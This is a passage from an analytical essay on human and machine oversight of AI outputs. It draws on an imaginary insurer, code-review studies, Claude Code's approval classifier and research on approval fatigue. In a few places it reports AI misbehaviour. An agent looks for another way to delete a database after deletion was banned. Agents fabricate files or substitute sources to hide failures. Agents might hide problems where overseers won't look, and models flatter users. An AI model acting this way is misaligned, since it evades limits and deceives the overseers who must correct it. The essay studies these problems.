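The arithmetic assumes that reviewers choose the letters at random and notice every error. If they catch only 60% of errors, 300 apparently clean letters put the limit at 1.7% instead of 1%, and a measured rate of 2% corresponds to a true rate of 3.3%. Reviewers should therefore read sampled letters more slowly than they would for approval, with the claim file open.

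Sampling is also slow to detect a change. If the error rate doubled from 2% to 4% overnight, the next day's 500 letters would contain about 20 errors instead of 10, a difference almost small enough to be chance. Pooling five days of letters makes the change easier to detect, but a bad model update would then stay in use for a week. A manager also should not check the figures every morning and loosen review after the first good run, because even a poor system will eventually have one.

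### When reading an output pays

Knowing the error rate does not settle whether to keep reading. That also depends on what errors and readings cost. Reading an output pays when

p × d × L > c + the cost of good outputs that reviewers wrongly change.

Here p is the error rate, d the detection rate, L the loss from each error that gets through, and c the cost of reading one output. The left-hand side is the loss that one reading prevents on average.

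For the insurer, let p be 2%, d 60% and c €1, the cost of three minutes at €20 an hour. If an error costs €50, each reading prevents an average of €0.60 in losses but costs €1, so reading all 10,000 letters loses €4,000 a day. If an error costs €200, each reading prevents an average of €2.40, and reading them all saves a net €14,000 a day. Review breaks even when an error costs about €83.

Those figures leave out the harm reviewers do. If they spoil one good letter in 200, and a spoiled letter also costs €200, each reading costs a further €0.98. The gain per letter then falls from €1.40 to €0.42.

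Under this rule, review might loosen as a system improves. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, an error has to cost about €333 before reading every letter is worth the money. The result depends just as much on the share of errors that reviewers catch. At the original error rate, if they catch 30% instead of 60%, the break-even loss doubles to €167. Poor reviewers therefore weaken the financial case for review even when the letters are no better.

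L is the hardest number to estimate. If the insurer counts only its own costs, a customer who wrongly believes they have no flood cover costs it nothing and may even save it money. The calculation would then favour not reviewing the letters that matter most to customers. Anyone who uses the rule to justify lighter review should include the customer's loss in L. They should also check which errors reviewers catch, since clerks who notice misspelt names but miss wrong deadlines prevent less harm than an average L implies.

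### Routing by confidence

The rule need not require the same level of review for every letter. Many systems can attach a confidence score to an output, so the insurer could have clerks review the letters with low scores and send the rest without review.

Suppose the software marks 8,000 of the 10,000 letters as 99.5% likely to be right, and the scores are accurate. Those letters contain 40 errors, and the other 2,000 contain 160, an error rate of 8%. Even if each error loses only €50, reading a doubtful letter costs €1 and prevents an average loss of €2.40. Reading every letter would produce a net loss of €4,000 a day, whereas reading only the doubtful ones would produce a net gain of €2,800.

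This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 99.5% of the letters marked 99.5% are right. If the scores carry no information, the unread letters have the same 2% error rate as the ones the clerks read. The unread letters then contain 160 of the 200 errors, and the insurer loses €800.

Scores that are consistently too high but still rank letters correctly are easier to repair. The insurer can work out how often letters at each score are right and replace the score with that figure. To do so, it needs letters that someone has carefully checked, including some from the high-confidence group. If nobody reads that group, the insurer won't find out when a new model or a new kind of claim has made the scores wrong.

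### An experiment on when to automate

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, used a fact-checking task to test routing by confidence. Participants recruited online judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of a larger prize. The AI was GPT-4o without web access. The researchers calibrated its scores by sorting them into 200 groups and calculating the share of true statements in each.

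In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and saw the AI's probability every time. The researchers used their answers to estimate how often people were right at each level of AI confidence. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people were right 62% of the time, which was better than the AI alone. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people would have been right more often if they had copied the AI's answer. The researchers concluded that the AI should decide those cases alone and leave the rest to people.

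They then tested this and other arrangements on a new group. The table gives the results, with the AI's own accuracy for comparison.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three broad signals from the AI | 72.5% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident; otherwise people, without its probability | 74.7% |
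| The AI when confident; otherwise people, with its probability | 74.9% |

Routing the uncertain cases to people worked best, improving performance by 1.6 percentage points over the AI alone. Showing people the AI's probability for those cases made no significant difference, because a probability near 50% gave them little information. But if an organisation insists that people make every decision, it should show them the AI's assessment, since withholding it lowered performance by 3.5 points.

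The participants' main fault was overruling the AI too often, the opposite of automation bias, mostly because they overestimated the quality of their own information. Of the statements they rated as certainly false in the first stage, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's assessment was certain than when it was inconclusive, but Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort lowered accuracy only modestly.

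The best division of work between people and a model depends on the model. Agarwal and colleagues re-estimated it for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using the original participants' behaviour. The share of statements that should go to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the benefit of involving them fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. With web access, Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. Accuracy would have fallen to an estimated 83.0% if people had seen its assessments and made every decision.

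Asking a chatbot how sure it is may be less reliable than using its internal probabilities. GPT-4o's accuracy of 73.3% in the study came from the probabilities it assigned internally to the words "true" and "false". When the researchers asked it to state a probability instead, its accuracy fell to 67.5%, barely above the 66% achievable by calling every statement true. Internal probabilities are not readily available from newer reasoning models, so a deployer may have only the stated ones.

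An insurer should not copy the thresholds. The participants were amateurs who spent less than a minute on a typical statement, and earlier work found that radiologists had the opposite problem, trusting the AI too little, and were not overconfident. A true-or-false answer is also much simpler to judge than a letter. The experiment counted every mistake equally, but some mistakes matter much more than others to a real organisation.

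### Rare and severe errors

Critics of staged review object that an average error rate can look reassuring while a few people suffer serious harm. For example, an overall rate of 2% could combine a 1% rate among 9,500 ordinary letters with a 21% rate among 500 letters about floods. A random sample of 500 letters would include about 25 flood letters, about five of them wrong, but a manager who saw only the overall rate would have no reason to suspect a problem.

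The remedy for uneven error rates is to sample each type of letter separately and loosen review only for types whose own samples support it. This requires more reading, because the insurer needs 300 clean letters of each type to apply the same 1% limit everywhere. Rare types may take months to reach that number and should stay under full approval until they do.

Sampling is much less effective at catching errors that are rare everywhere. Suppose one letter in 10,000 wrongly tells a seriously ill customer that their treatment is not covered, and the insurer sends one such letter a day. A daily sample of 500 letters would find one about every 20 days, after about 19 others had gone out. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000, reviewers would need to read 30,000 letters without finding this error, which would take 1,500 hours.

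Supporters of staged review can answer that the decision in such cases should depend on the possible harm, regardless of the record. Under the cost rule, a possible loss of €20,000 makes reading worthwhile even at an error rate of one in 10,000, provided reviewers catch most of the errors. The insurer could therefore permanently require approval for every letter that refuses medical treatment, much as Dayos keeps its agent away from security changes. It should select those letters by the customer's request and the type of claim, because a model that has misread the claim may also label its own reply as routine.

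## The view that machines should do most of the checking

Staged review still relies on people to read the riskiest outputs and a sample of the rest. A third camp thinks this leaves people with too much of the work, and wants software to check every output while people set the rules and handle the cases the software cannot settle.

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued for something close to this in a 2026 interview with The Register, a technology news site. He said a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard", because people are inconsistent. When asked to approve one action after another, they begin well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them with a nurse who answers every alarm on the first day but no longer does after weeks of false alarms. The interview reached a wider audience through The Next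 Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, whose headline goes further than the remarks the article quotes.

On this account, Amazon instead limits what its agents can do. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and software narrows those permissions for each task. Brandwine admits that none of this is foolproof. An agent that plans to upgrade a database by deleting and rebuilding it may respond to a ban on deletion by looking for another way to delete the database. He got better results by telling the agent why the action was forbidden.

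Amazon has a commercial interest in the argument. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* lists the agents Amazon sells, including a recruiter that interviews job applicants with no human in the loop. But the point about repetition doesn't depend on who makes it, and supporters make two others. First, a model can write in seconds a letter that takes three minutes to read, so an organisation that doubles its output needs twice as many reviewers, whereas a software check costs very little per letter. Second, on some tasks the model is already more accurate than the person who would review it.

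### From fixed rules to human judgement

Fixed rules are the cheapest checks to run. The imaginary insurer's software could confirm that each letter names the right customer, gives a real claim number and, if it refuses a claim, includes a paragraph on appeals. Such rules work the same way however many letters there are, and they catch omissions that somebody foresaw. They cannot assess whether the reasons given for a refusal make sense.

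Fixed tests can also block a whole version of a system before release. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release gate for a marketing-analytics assistant that a company was still testing internally. The gate tested each new version on a bank of questions, 59 at first and eventually 133, and scored the answers on five measures: task success, memory of the conversation, speed, safety, and the share of answers that cited a source when they needed one. A version that met all five targets went ahead. If a version narrowly missed a target, engineers investigated. The gate rejected any version that scored below 70% of a target, which for citations meant below 56%.

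The gate rejected two versions in 38 runs, both at the beginning, when only half of the relevant answers cited a source. It would have passed both without the citation measure. A typical run took about seven minutes. No version that passed failed a later run, but that finding relies on the gate's own measurements, and the assistant had no outside users who might have judged the versions differently.

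The next kind of check compares an output with its sources. The insurer's software could look up each date and sum of money in the policy and the claim file. Maiorano's citation measure was a crude version of this. It checked for a citation but not whether the source supported the claim, and Maiorano acknowledges that a system could game it. Even a thorough comparison misses errors in the source itself. Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. Only one involved AI tools, and *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the company's explanation that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Software that compared the advice with the wiki could have approved it.

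After the rules and source checks, a machine judge receives the output and a rubric, a written list of what to look for. Maiorano's judge checked whether the answer dealt with what the user had asked, contained no invented features or data, and stayed within safe limits. It accepted an answer only if all three were true, and gave a one-sentence reason. A judge can assess tone or relevance, which no fixed rule can, but its verdicts depend heavily on the wording of the rubric, as the tests of AI scribes showed.

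People then review only the outputs that the machine flags. Suppose the insurer's judge flags 80% of the 200 wrong letters each day and 5% of the 9,800 good ones. Clerks then receive 650 letters, about a quarter of them wrong. Reading these takes 32.5 hours, compared with 500 for all 10,000, but the other 40 wrong letters go out unread.

This arrangement saves a lot of time, but its effect on errors is less clear. If clerks catch 60% of the errors in the letters they read, they would stop 96 of the 160 flagged errors, compared with 120 if they read every letter. To do as well as before, they would have to catch 75% of the flagged errors. They might well manage that, because the judge can point to the doubtful sentence and because clerks who expect one letter in four to be wrong have a reason to look. They could also read more slowly, since even at ten minutes a letter the work would take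 only 108 hours. An insurer that adopts this arrangement should measure the clerks' detection rate on flagged letters, because the benefit depends on it.

### Approvals in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has moved approvals from its users to software. By default, it used to ask before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives approval fatigue as the reason for seeking an alternative. Users who tired of the prompts could turn them off or confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off environment that they had to configure for each new capability.

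According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of the company's plans have by default sent each action to a classifier, software that decides whether to allow it. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

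Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented to them. This is more interesting than how often they rejected commands, since most commands are harmless. It may mean that people are more useful when they judge an agent's plans than when they judge each command. Anthropic benefits when customers leave its agent running for longer, but it still advises them to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

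### Code review when the code doubles

Programmers have more experience than most people with what happens when there is more output than reviewers have time to read. They usually submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before they are added to the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. By April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer had risen from 21 to 44. The study attributes roughly a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI but could not determine how much of the rest was due to AI.

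The company's pull requests more than tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, and machines did much of the reviewing that people could not cover.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before the target, although the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 at the end. On these percentages, the number that a person reviewed rose from 89 to about 210, and the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 100.

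Supporters of machine checking can point out that the share of pull requests reversing an earlier change did not rise afterwards, and that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Developers reverse a change only after somebody finds something wrong with it, and reviewers were now commenting on a much smaller share of the changes. Everyone also got automated review at about the same time, so the study has no comparison group for judging its effect.

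Research on open-source projects is also reassuring but limited. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) reports no broad decline in quality after projects adopted AI. Bug fixes made up a larger share of changes, but this seems to be because the total number of changes fell.

Few developers have handed review over completely. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% used it to generate comments with a person involved, and 13% to 23% let it do so on its own. 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. This could go wrong if the software directs them to the easy problems. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, cite earlier research in which reviewers with AI help found more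 minor issues but no more serious defects. They still want reviewers to supervise specialised agents, with people keeping control of the main decisions.

Writing code faster is worth much less if the later stages don't speed up too. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. With all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers made 180% more commits (recorded changes to code), worked on 50% more projects and issued 30% more releases. These figures slightly exaggerate the gap between commits and releases. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate a release effect for autonomous agents, which cannot release software directly. Without those agents, the increase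 in commits was 140%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the loss with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that extra output from the machine is a poor replacement for the human work that follows. If the two inputs have equal weight, output Y at the next stage is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

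where X is the AI-assisted output and H the human effort, both starting at 1. The equal weights are only for illustration. Doubling X then raises Y by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of X raises it by just 26%.

People who favour machine checking see this as a reason to automate review as well as writing. However, the figures don't separate review from testing, polishing and launching the software. More new apps appeared in the main app stores, but total usage in their first three months did not increase. Faster checking might therefore just produce more apps that few people use.

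### Whether adding a person helps

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, though many organisations assume the combination will do better. The combination did worse mainly in making decisions and did better in creating content. It tended to help when people alone were more accurate than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. The experiments date from before mid-2023, so the AI in them was much weaker than today's.

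Even a careful reviewer can make a good system worse. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the reviewer corrects half its errors, a gain of five percentage points. If the reviewer also makes more than about 5.6% of the model's right answers wrong, overall accuracy falls. For a model that is right 98% of the time, the limit is about 1%. If every error counts equally, a reviewer whose judgement stays the same while the model improves will eventually do more harm than good.

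Newer results mostly fit this pattern. In the diagnosis trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians working with an AI system did no better than the system alone. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, people helped when they decided only the cases the AI was unsure about, but the estimated benefit nearly disappeared with a newer model.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports a larger gap between machine and human. Its diagnostic system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard published cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The study did not test what would happen if physicians checked the system's diagnoses. A physician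 who would never have thought of a rare disease may still be able to confirm it from a test result, or notice that the patient is allergic to the proposed drug.

The case for leaving people out is therefore strongest when a decision has a clear right answer, all the evidence is on file and the model is already more accurate than the person. The insurer's letters meet these conditions only in part. Approving or rejecting a draft is a decision, but rewriting it is closer to the creative tasks in which people and models together did better.

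### How far a machine judge agrees with people

If machines do most of the checking, someone has to check that their verdicts are sensible. Maiorano gave a machine judge and two human graders 60 of the assistant's answers, 20 that the automated gate had failed and 40 that it had passed. Neither the judge nor the graders saw the gate's verdicts.

Simple agreement is a misleading measure here, because two graders who each pass most answers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and e the agreement expected by chance, then

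κ = (p − e) ÷ (1 − e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge and the gate agreed on 38 of the 60 answers, or 63.3%. The judge passed 44 answers and the gate 40, so by chance they would have agreed on (44/60 × 40/60) + (16/60 × 20/60), or 57.8%, of the answers. Kappa is therefore 5.6 ÷ 42.2, or about 0.13.

| Pair | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
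| Judge and gate | 63.3% | 0.132 |
| First human and gate | 66.7% | 0.167 |
| Second human and gate | 63.3% | 0.000 |
| Judge and first human | 80.0% | 0.444 |
| Judge and second human | 73.3% | 0.149 |
| First and second human | 83.3% | 0.359 |

Maiorano replies that the gate and the readers were checking for different things. The gate had failed 16 of the 20 answers for being too slow and the other four for technical faults such as using the wrong part of the system. Neither kind of problem shows in the text. The judge rejected nine answers that the gate had passed, for faults such as invented features and replies that broke off early. On this account, an organisation needs both kinds of check because each finds faults that the other misses.

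That is a good explanation of the gate's low scores, but it doesn't explain the disagreements between the judge and the two people, because all three were assessing the content of the answers. The two humans agreed with each other only moderately (last row of the table), and the judge agreed more closely with the first human than the second human did. With 60 answers, a few changed verdicts could reverse that order. Still, a low kappa between a judge and a human grader cannot show which of them is wrong. The insurer's staff would need to agree on what counts as a material error before the insurer could tell whether a machine judge was good at finding one.

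The judge also came from the same family of models as the assistant it was judging, so the two may have tended to miss some of the same errors. Machine judges are poor at detecting omissions, as the tests on clinical notes showed.

### Checkers that trust other tools

Another problem is that models can show a form of automation bias themselves. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to look for security flaws in short pieces of code and gave them notes from an automatic code-analysis program. Some of the notes were false, either reporting a safety check that the code lacked (a false assurance) or reporting that a check was missing when it was there (a false alarm).

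In experiments on 11 model configurations from four vendors, false assurances lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to search for the missing check and find it. In the insurer's case, the equivalent risk is that a judge reads "deadline verified" in the output of an earlier step and doesn't check the deadline.

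The case for layers of machine checks depends on each layer catching some of the errors the last one missed. If an insurer's system makes 200 errors a day and one machine judge catches 80% of them, 40 remain. A second judge that is equally good and fully independent would reduce them to eight. If the second judge accepts whatever the first has passed, it catches none of the 40, though the company still pays for it.

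Supporters of machine checking reply that this is a design fault that can be fixed. Telling the models to be more sceptical did not work reliably, and the best instruction Liu and Gao tried failed when they repeated the test on new code. It helped to have a model check each of the tool's claims against the code in a separate step and then show the auditing model which claims were false. For one model, this raised accuracy by 12 points when the tool's assurances were false and did not lower it when they were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant. Liu and Gao therefore advise builders of such systems to verify a tool's guarantees before a model relies on them.

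Another reply is that machine checkers are at least easy to test. The insurer could slip 100 letters with known errors into each day's work, count how many the judge flags, and repeat the test after every model update. Doing the same with clerks would take up their time and might annoy them. The test covers only the kinds of error someone thought to plant, so it works better for familiar errors, such as wrong deadlines, than for unforeseen ones.

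Supporters also rarely propose removing people altogether. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and track the code that people no longer read. Amazon seems to have faced the same choice after its outages. Roytburg cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which a senior vice-president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site and acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

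## The view that human oversight gives false assurance

Sceptics of human oversight agree with Amazon's Eric Brandwine that people soon approve things carelessly. They want organisations to stop counting a reviewer as a safeguard until someone has shown that the reviewer catches errors, but they don't conclude that software should do the checking instead. Some argue that a reviewer who catches little can be worse than none, because having one leads an organisation to use a system it would otherwise refuse.

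Suppose the imaginary insurer's directors will tolerate at most 50 wrong letters a day. The model writes 200, so they would reject it. A manager then proposes that clerks approve every letter, and assumes they will catch 80% of the errors. That would leave 40, so the directors agree to use the model. In practice the clerks catch 30%, and 140 wrong letters go out each day. The clerks help by stopping 60 errors, but the harm comes from the directors' decision, which relied on a detection rate nobody had measured.

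Whether customers end up worse off depends on what the insurer would have done otherwise. If clerks writing the letters themselves would get 1% wrong, customers would have received 100 wrong letters a day, and the new system is worse. At 3%, they would have received 300, and even badly reviewed drafts are an improvement. The argument also assumes that the directors would otherwise have refused to launch the system. If they would have launched it anyway, review leaves customers better off by catching 60 errors.

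Some rules, including the British guidance on AI scribes and Article 22 of the GDPR, treat a system more leniently when a person reviews its output. Neither of these two sets a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch.

### Policies that rely on a human overseer

In the best-known version of this argument, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. Second, the policies therefore make it acceptable to use faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. Agencies gain a false sense of security, and both they and their vendors can avoid answering for the harm the algorithms cause.

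One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score when sentencing. The defendant had objected that the vendor kept its method secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and ruled that the score must not determine the sentence, trusting judges to give it proper weight. But a judge warned that such scores may be unreliable still cannot tell whether a particular defendant's score is too high.

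Green doubts that better-designed oversight would be enough, and proposes moving the burden of proof to the institution that wants to use the algorithm. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and produce empirical evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if they were approved.

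This proposal would have stopped the insurer's directors from relying on the manager's guess. It is harder to apply outside government because an insurer has no electorate, though a regulator might fill a similar role. The proposal could also delay a system that makes fewer mistakes than the overworked officials it would help. A fair test would therefore also measure the officials' current error rate.

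Similar doubts have arisen about the EU's AI Act, which in Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Universiteit Leiden (2026) describes a book chapter in which Melanie Fink groups these requirements under the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. Fink cautions against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer.

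### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why oversight may become harder as machines improve. The paper deals mainly with industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left operators to watch the controls and take over when something went wrong.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator who has only monitored the plant for years may run it like a beginner when an alarm sounds and it needs unusual handling. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no time for that.

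According to Bainbridge, experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Managers tried to keep operators attentive by making them write a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a clerk can click "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

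Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for operators to check a computer's decisions when managers had installed the computer because it made better decisions than they did. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

Reading letters differs from watching dials because every letter requires the clerk to do something, and the clerk can safely take ten minutes over it. Errors are also fairly common at first, at one for every two and a half hours of reading. If the model improves until only 0.1% of letters are wrong, a clerk who reads for six hours a day will meet one error every 50 hours, or less than once in eight days. Customers are still better off, because the model now writes only 10 wrong letters a day, but the insurer can no longer assume that its clerks catch the same share of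 errors as before.

Bainbridge also recommended that automatic systems should fail obviously, which a language model's well-written false sentences do not.

### A user who is also the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that using and supervising these systems weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and users' own accounts.

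The problem starts when the person reviewing the work also wants it finished. A programmer who asks an agent to repair a payments page also has to judge whether the agent's steps are safe, and every refusal delays the programmer's own work. The insurer's clerks, by contrast, don't need any particular letter to go out, although an hourly target would give them a similar reason to approve it.

An agent also produces plans, reasoning, commands and messages faster than anyone can review them, and the programmer may be unable to answer even a simple question, such as why the agent chose a particular tool. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers coped by taking shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

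*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster and on a larger scale than their overseers can follow. Reviewers come to trust the output too much, approve requests by reflex, and may eventually stop engaging with them. The report warns that this can develop unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that if more output is easy to produce and review capacity grows slowly, review becomes nominal once output persistently exceeds that capacity.

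Saturation goes unnoticed because faster reading can keep the backlog from growing. Suppose the insurer's clerks have a combined 400 hours a day for reading, which is enough for 8,000 letters at three minutes each. If 10,000 letters arrive each day, 10,000 will be waiting after a five-day week. The insurer can hire more clerks or let customers wait, but the backlog will also stop growing if the clerks spend 2.4 minutes on each letter instead of three. A manager who tracks only the backlog would see this as an improvement.

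### Approval fatigue

Repeated requests for approval are the next step in Mitchell and colleagues' account. An experiment by Anthropic gives some idea of how much attention people lose as requests accumulate. The company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks with its programming agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

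This supports the claim that people become less careful, but it also suggests that fatigue is the smaller part of the problem. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early, and breaks would not have helped them much. Each tester saw only one such command, so the decline is measured across different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the faster clickers. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also benefits if customers prefer its automatic checks.

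### Loss of skill

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people who hand work to AI gradually lose the skills they need to check it. There is less evidence for this loss of skill than for fatigue, which rest may cure.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in only one study, which Mitchell and colleagues also cite. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a relative fall of about a fifth. The result is worrying, but the study was not randomised, so a change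 in the patients or the season may explain part of the fall.

Most of the randomised experiments concern people learning something new, and their results differ. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. In another experiment, with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Participants who used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who used it to write text for them lost their gains once the assistant was gone.

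An experiment with logic puzzles had a similar result. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, but that their skill depended more on how much reasoning they did themselves than on how often they asked. In both studies people chose how to use the AI, so weaker learners may have relied on it more. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such experiments alone do not establish lasting skill loss.

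These results matter most for the insurer's new staff. Its current clerks have written thousands of letters and know what a correct one contains, but a clerk hired next year may only ever approve drafts. Bainbridge reported the same concern about automated plants, which were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators. Later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills.

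### Careless approvals as training data

The argument ends with a feedback loop, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential". Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. A tired overseer may approve any plan that reads smoothly. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which give the next overseer even less reason to stop and think.

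Suppose, with invented figures, that overseers approve 97% of plans that sound confident and 85% of plans that list their own risks, though both kinds are wrong equally often. A developer who trains the agent to win approval will get more plans that sound confident, even if nobody intends this, because the developer is rewarding approval as a stand-in for correct work.

Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence for parts of the loop. In some research, users preferred and trusted models that flattered them, and in other research, agents hid their failures by fabricating files or substituting sources. They do not document a case in which tired overseers' approvals made an agent harder to oversee. They also suggest that an agent could hide problems where it predicts its overseer won't look, which goes further than the evidence that agents sometimes conceal failures.

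A developer could look for the loop by tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. The developer could weaken the loop by having rested experts recheck a sample of approvals before using any of them for training.

### Three objections

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines and autocomplete. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan already running. They also point to users' reports of failing attention and to a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Finally, they argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

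The comparison with search engines seems weak, for the reason they give. The brain study adds little, since it did not test whether anyone could spot an error. But the objection could still hold, because the results on skill are mixed and some people evidently learn well with AI. People can also adapt in the wrong direction. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

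Another objection is that better explanations, logs and review screens will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and propose several such tools themselves. But they reply that explanations can be wrong or can fix an opinion in the reader's mind, and that no screen can make up for an exhausted or unqualified reviewer. This reply is convincing, though it leaves open how much the tools help, which trials would have to measure. A better screen still won't give the insurer's clerks time to read 10,000 letters if they have time for only 4,000.

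The third objection is that alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this, that current rules require oversight, and that models trained on people's preferences inherit the raters' faults. They add that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them.

These are good answers to the claim that AI will need no oversight. They are weaker against the narrower claim that a model may become so accurate at one task that a reviewer adds nothing, as nearly happened in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. A sceptic could accept that narrower claim, and the insurer's directors would then have to approve the system based on the model's error rate, without counting on clerks to reduce it.

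### Oversight between people

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) objects that research and regulation tend to treat oversight as a matter between one person and one machine. Drawing on sociology, Banks argues that professional expertise comes from people's dealings with each other, and that good oversight therefore depends on the relationships that professionals who use a system have with their colleagues, its developers and the people their decisions affect.

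Banks expects AI to weaken some of these ties. A professional who gets a confident answer from a model may not ask a colleague. Banks also cites a study in which leading models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and suggests that users may become less willing to accept criticism. Both effects are plausible, but they are predictions about workplaces the study did not examine.

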